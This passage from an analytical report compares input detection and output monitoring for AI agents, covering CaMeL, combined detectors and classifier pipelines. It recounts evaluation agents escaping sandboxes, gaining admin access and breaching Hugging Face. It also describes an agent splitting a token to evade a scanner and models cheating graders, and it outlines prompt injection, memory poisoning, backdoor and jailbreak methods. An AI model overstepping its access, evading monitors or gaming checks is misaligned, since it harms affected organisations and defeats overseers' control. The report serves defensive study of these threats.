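- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
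- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made Artifactory unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline and rebuilt it without the known weaknesses.
- On 7 July the evaluations resumed, and the next day agents reached the internet again.
- Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 19 July another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in. Hugging Face had disclosed it three days earlier.

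Monitoring effects had raised alerts twice before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act as well as to notice, which seems right. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the breach, since the July agents used a different flaw. But the leaders of incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

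Other monitoring was missing. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards so the test could measure the models' full ability. Its monitoring of reasoning concentrated on internal coding, while these agents were running for research. The coverage figure of more than 99.9% was for coding traffic, so it didn't apply to ExploitGym.

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training runs and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also adding decoys that trigger an alarm when an agent touches them, and building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

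OpenAI claims that the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, the check that reviews risky actions in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both claims benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI already knew what to look for. An extra day's warning would have changed little if staff had treated it like the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

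In a later incident, in September 2026, an OpenAI agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's account, in which the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. That is much longer than the 30 minutes in OpenAI's new rule, although it's unclear from the quoted account whether the rule applied to this alert.

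OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company paused some of its training for two weeks while it expanded monitoring coverage and strengthened its research environments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing cost of the wider monitoring during development at 20%.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

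OpenAI relies on agents' reasoning partly because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. The model that split the access token wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions in millions of earlier traces. It found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the incident, and that the models were very explicit when they planned to deceive an automated grader. The models' actions alone would often have left their motives unclear.

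In Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's own justifications more influence. Both companies may be right, since deciding quickly about one action is a different task from reviewing a whole session.

A model's reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it reflects what the model will do. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, is harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. The monitor is also a language model, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. OpenAI partly addresses this by having several monitors, including older models, read each trace.

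### The privacy cost of recording whole sessions

A monitor that reads everything also reads a lot of private material. In the hijacked inbox session, the trace contains twelve emails and forty older messages, many from people who don't know an agent is involved. If the company stores the trace for review, it creates another copy of the mail that an attacker could steal.

False alarms make this worse, because people have to read the flagged sessions. Snowflake's reviewers examined the requests and actions in 561 sessions of authorised work to confirm 21 real cases. Snowflake requires a written reason for each decision and tells reviewers not to treat an alert as a conclusion about a person's intent or misconduct.

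Snowflake's software also tries to limit what the model receives. It replaces identities with aliases that apply only within one session and automatically removes sensitive data. If a final scan still finds something sensitive, the software sends none of that session to the model. This protects the data, but it also means the model can't check that session, and an agent that has been collecting passwords may be especially likely to produce a session that fails the scan. Snowflake records these failures so that unchecked sessions aren't mistaken for harmless ones.

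Aliases can remove evidence too. In one of the violations that Yang and colleagues planted, an agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the one the user approved. If an alias replaces each address, the monitor can still tell that the two are different, but not that one imitates the other. The information about roles and permissions that reduced Snowflake's false alarms also describes employees.

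OpenAI offers its customers a service called Private Safety Processing. Snowflake, which helped design it, describes automated safety reviews that don't require OpenAI to keep the customer's content. No outside person reads the sessions, and customers investigate the alerts themselves and decide what to share. OpenAI would learn whether an alert was correct only if the customer told it, so the added privacy may make the monitor's error rates harder to measure.

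## Which approach suits which threat, and how can they be combined?

An input check can score an email and then discard it, so it avoids much of the privacy risk of recording whole sessions. It is also usually faster than judging an agent's actions. However, it can't detect harm that involves no hostile text.

| | Input detection | Output-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The user's request, emails, web pages and other tool results | Replies, tool calls, effects on systems and sometimes reasoning |
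| When it can act | Before the model reads the text | Before a call runs, later in the session or afterwards |
| Typical cost | Almost nothing for fixed patterns; 20 to 90 milliseconds per 512 tokens for a small classifier | Almost nothing for written rules; one to eight seconds per check by a language model; minutes for a sandbox run |
| What makes it fail | Rewording, requests that sound ordinary, harm with no attacker | Harm that resembles the user's task, a single irreversible act, behaviour that nothing has triggered yet |
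| Attempts or successes? | Both, but it usually can't tell which attempts succeeded | Mostly successes, plus attempts that produce a failed or refused call |

Detecting failed attacks is useful because they are common and give early warning. In the AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used, failed attacks outnumbered hijacked sessions by more than two to one. An output monitor that flags only hijacks would miss all of these failures, but an input detector could report them. A mail administrator could then block the sender and search other inboxes before the attacker finds wording that works.

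Monitoring behaviour can also reveal some attempted attacks. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls could expose it early. The centre published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

### Matching the checks to the three sources of harm

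Both approaches can detect prompt injection. Checking the agent's actions protects better against reworded attacks, but an attack that only slants a summary involves no suspicious tool call. Checking the input or the reply is more useful against such attacks.

When the user is malicious, the request is often the best evidence, but a check on the request may miss someone who describes fraudulent emails as a routine customer notice. The developer therefore also needs a monitor that compares the assistant's actions with a policy. A monitor that flags unusual behaviour can't replace it if the assistant often sends mail to many people, because the fraudulent emails would look normal.

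When nobody attacks the agent, as in the Hugging Face incident, only output-based monitoring can help. If an agent is about to delete three hundred messages to tidy an inbox, the monitor has to act before the deletion unless the user has a backup.

### The case for monitoring the whole system

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that developers should expect some attacks to succeed and monitor applications continuously after release. They base this approach on endpoint detection and response, in which a security team records activity on a company's computers to investigate and contain intrusions. They divide an application's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the final answer, and recommend what to record for fourteen kinds of threat.

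Some of these records concern actions. If a payment tool usually transfers less than $1,000, the system should block a call for a much larger amount. If people keep reversing an agent's actions soon afterward, the automation may be misfiring or under attack. Other records concern inputs. If a tool that should return only true or false returns a sentence, it may be delivering a planted instruction. Zhang and colleagues also recommend searching prompts and retrieved documents for suspicious phrases, which is signature detection and has its usual weaknesses. Their proposal therefore supports combining the two approaches.

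They argue that three alternatives have limits. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Guardrails judge individual inputs, outputs or sequences of actions, and can miss harm that spreads across several stages. Safety training can't produce a perfect model. The objection to guardrails is persuasive for attacks that span several sessions or agents, but weaker for a monitor that follows an agent's whole trace and can pause the agent.

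The proposal argues for a design without testing it experimentally, so it doesn't show how many false alarms fourteen sets of checks would raise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reading everything with a language model would be slow, so they recommend fixed checks that take little compute for all traffic and a language model only for risky or ambiguous cases.

### The case for limiting what an agent can do

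David C prefers using ordinary software to limit an agent's actions over trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He compares an LLM to a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority can trick into misusing its own. He thinks nobody can fully prevent this, so he advises developers to limit the damage. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases.

He recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the mail assistant could not search the mailbox after reading the stranger's email, because the stranger can't search it. The theft would fail even if nobody detected it. But the user could no longer ask the assistant to answer the stranger with details from an old message.

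OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly argues that input classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. In one attack that researchers reported in 2025, an email looked like a follow-up to a restructuring meeting and claimed that the assistant had permission to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests.

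OpenAI looks for dangerous combinations of a source, which gives an attacker influence over the agent, and a sink, a capability that could do harm, such as sending data to a third party. Its Safe Url mechanism checks whether the agent is about to send out information it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way. Safe Url doesn't have to decide whether an attack caused the transfer.

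CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, goes further by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design. Applied to the inbox, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the unread messages, has them summarised and shows the summary.
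2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the twelve emails.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns the summary. The interpreter stores the summary as a value that the privileged model never reads.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it checks a policy against the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

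The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, so it can spoil the summary but can't add a send call to the program, no matter how the stranger words it.

An attacker may still be able to change the data in a legitimate call. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting. Someone who can post in the channel might get the quarantined model to return a different address. CaMeL's tags would show that the address came from the channel, and a policy could refuse addresses from untrusted sources. But that policy would also refuse Bob's real address, because it comes from the same channel.

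CaMeL's policies judge one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible paths and tests them against rules such as

Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation))

Under one rule, an agent in a security centre can disconnect a computer only with approval from the incident response team. If a path through the program breaks the rule, the software describes it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

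CaMeL is much less effective against the other two sources of harm, malicious users and model mistakes. It treats the user's request as trusted, so a malicious user can ask for a harmful program. If the privileged model misinterprets an honest request, it can write a program that deletes three hundred messages, and the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids the deletion.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) note that a planted line could also end up in a summary and mislead its reader. In another of their examples, a program uses a secret number to decide how many times to fetch a page, so anyone who can count the visits learns the number. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and propose their own additions to CaMeL, but both problems follow directly from its design.

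Systems with several agents have another weakness. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address too. The database agent and the coordinator ignored it. But the coordinator put the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats everything in a request as trusted instructions from its user. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address.

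Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this flaw by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels, so the flaw rarely affected these tests. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

CaMeL is also hard to use with agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents normally look at the screen before each step, but CaMeL's planner must never receive untrusted content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a program in advance, with branches for everything the agent was likely to encounter, such as having to close a cookie banner. This approach retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark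 of ordinary computer tasks.

Foerster and colleagues found that an attacker could still put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement. The agent would follow its existing branch for closing banners, click the advertisement and reach the attacker's site. They also point out that separating planning from reading is difficult when a task's steps are in untrusted data. For example, if the user asks an assistant to do whatever Alice's email requests, the planner can't write the program without knowing what Alice wants.

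Simpler permission limits also reduce how much an agent can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforced such limits on AgentDojo tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reported that utility fell by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person to approve actions that needed permission. A 2026 SC Media article by a writer at the security company Sophos reported that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or a similar design. The article recommended more conventional limits in the meantime, such as keeping passwords out of the model's reach, and warned that a sandbox can't prevent an agent from misusing tools and credentials that it needs for its job.

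### What monitoring actions can miss

An agent can cause harm using only actions it has permission to take. Suppose an assistant is allowed to read mail and create calendar events. A planted instruction could make it copy a confidential message into a meeting description and invite an outsider. To catch this, a monitor would have to connect reading the message with creating the meeting and recognise that the user did not intend the combination. If the steps happen in different sessions or through different agents, a monitor that reads one trace at a time never has all the evidence.

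In the inbox session, the agent searches thirty days of mail before sending any, which gives a monitor a chance to intervene. Other harm is complete as soon as it becomes visible. The first batch of unread emails might already contain a password reset code, which the agent could leak in a single call, perhaps by opening a web page with the code in its address. A monitor that waits for a suspicious sequence would be too late, and even a check before the call would fail if it treated opening a page as harmless reading. Safe Url handles this case by examining the data that the call would send out.

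Harmful behaviour may also be delayed. Chu describes attacks that plant text in an agent's memory in one session and use it weeks later. Both steps can look normal, and neither session contains evidence of both. One such attack, MINJA, planted its entries 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries. An input check may be able to catch the text before the agent stores it, while an output monitor may have nothing to detect until the agent uses it.

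A backdoor in the model itself is even harder to detect. An attacker who can influence training may teach a model to behave well until it encounters a particular trigger. Chu cites work by Hubinger and colleagues showing that standard safety training does not remove such backdoors. Monitoring normal sessions can't reveal a trigger that never appears in them. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers tests attacks that cross sessions or wait for a trigger, so published detection rates don't cover these attacks.

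Chu also offers a proof that a defence at one layer of an agent, such as memory or tools, cannot detect an attack placed in another. This conclusion seems too strong, because the proof assumes that the attack changes nothing in the layer the defence reads. A poisoned memory can later change a tool call, and a monitor of tool calls can detect that change. The conclusion does hold until the agent uses the poisoned memory.

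### Combining two detectors

A developer who uses both approaches has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose an input detector and an output detector each have a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, make independent errors, and monitor 1,000 sessions of which 20 are hijacked. The developer can raise an alert when either detector fires, or only when both do.

For an alert when either fires:

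- recall = 1 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.96
- false-positive rate = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

For an alert only when both fire:

- recall = 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64
- false-positive rate = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

| Rule | Recall | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 0.80 | 16 | 49 | 0.25 |
| Either fires | 0.96 | 19.2 | 95.6 | 0.17 |
| Both fire | 0.64 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 0.84 |

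Alerting when either detector fires catches about three more hijacks than using one detector alone, but nearly doubles the false alarms. This may suit an audit in which a missed hijack would do a lot of harm and reviewing a session takes little effort. Alerting only when both fire removes almost all the false alarms but misses more than a third of the hijacks, so it suits a monitor that interrupts the user.

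An alert from either detector multiplies the odds of a hijack by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If both fire, the odds rise from 1:49 to about 5:1. If only one fires, the chance of a hijack is about 6%. The software could therefore block the action when both fire, and record the session or ask the user to confirm when only one does.

Requiring both detectors to fire would be a mistake for harm without an attacker. The input detector would rarely fire, so the combined recall would be close to zero even if the output detector caught every accident. An input detector also flags attacks that the agent ignores. If these are common, its false-positive rate for hijacks will be much higher than 0.05, although its alerts may still be useful as warnings.

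The calculation also assumes that the two detectors make errors independently, which is often untrue of real detectors. For example, both may raise a false alarm when the user asks the assistant to follow Alice's instructions, and both may miss a polite email that asks for a report to go to one extra recipient.

A correlation ρ between the detectors' errors shows how much this matters. If each detector makes an error with probability e, the chance that both do is

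e² + ρe(1 − e)

With ρ = 0.5, both detectors miss 12% of hijacks instead of 4%, and both flag 2.6% of harmless sessions instead of 0.25%. Requiring both alerts gives a recall of 0.72, but precision falls from 0.84 to 0.36. Alerting when either detector fires gives a recall of 0.88 instead of 0.96. Shared false alarms hurt performance more than shared misses because harmless sessions are far more common than hijacks.

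In Meta's tests of LlamaFirewall, slightly more attacks got past both guards than would be expected if the guards' misses were independent. An adaptive attacker can make the misses overlap more. Even if two detectors make independent errors on a fixed set of emails, an attacker who can try many emails will choose one that passes both.

### Reading the reply in the context of the conversation

Anthropic's earlier defence against jailbreaks used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Anthropic found a gap between the two checks, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got through.

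In one kind of attack, a user scatters a harmful question across harmless-looking text, such as functions in a computer program that each return a few words, and asks the model to put the question together and answer it. The input classifier receives only fragments. In another, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier can't identify the answer as harmful without the prompt that explains the code. These attacks often make the model's answers worse, some more than others. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another.

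Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then evaluates the reply in the context of that prompt as the model writes it. This makes disguised answers easier to recognise, but it initially took 50% more compute because a larger model had to process the replies. They reduced the compute by having a smaller classifier check all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a more accurate one.

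The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As the protected model writes, it computes many internal numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model. In real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combines two scores:

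z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
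| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Its security advantage is less certain. Testers found one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, compared with the roughly four they would have found at the first system's rate, and a difference that small could partly be luck.

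Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in Anthropic's earlier paper. But their own version of the old two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

The probe may help partly because it makes different mistakes from a separate classifier. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak testing, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is some evidence that detectors miss fewer of the same attacks when they use different kinds of information, even if they learn from similar examples. They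 can still fail together if the software around them is faulty, and Cunningham and colleagues found that such bugs could create effective jailbreaks.

These results come from chat and concern users who ask for dangerous information. Cunningham and colleagues report no tests on agents. In a hijacked session, the user is innocent, and the hostile text may be in a document the agent read hundreds of calls earlier. The classifier would have to connect that text with a tool call that might be legitimate in another session. The 0.05% refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how often it would interrupt an agent's ordinary work.
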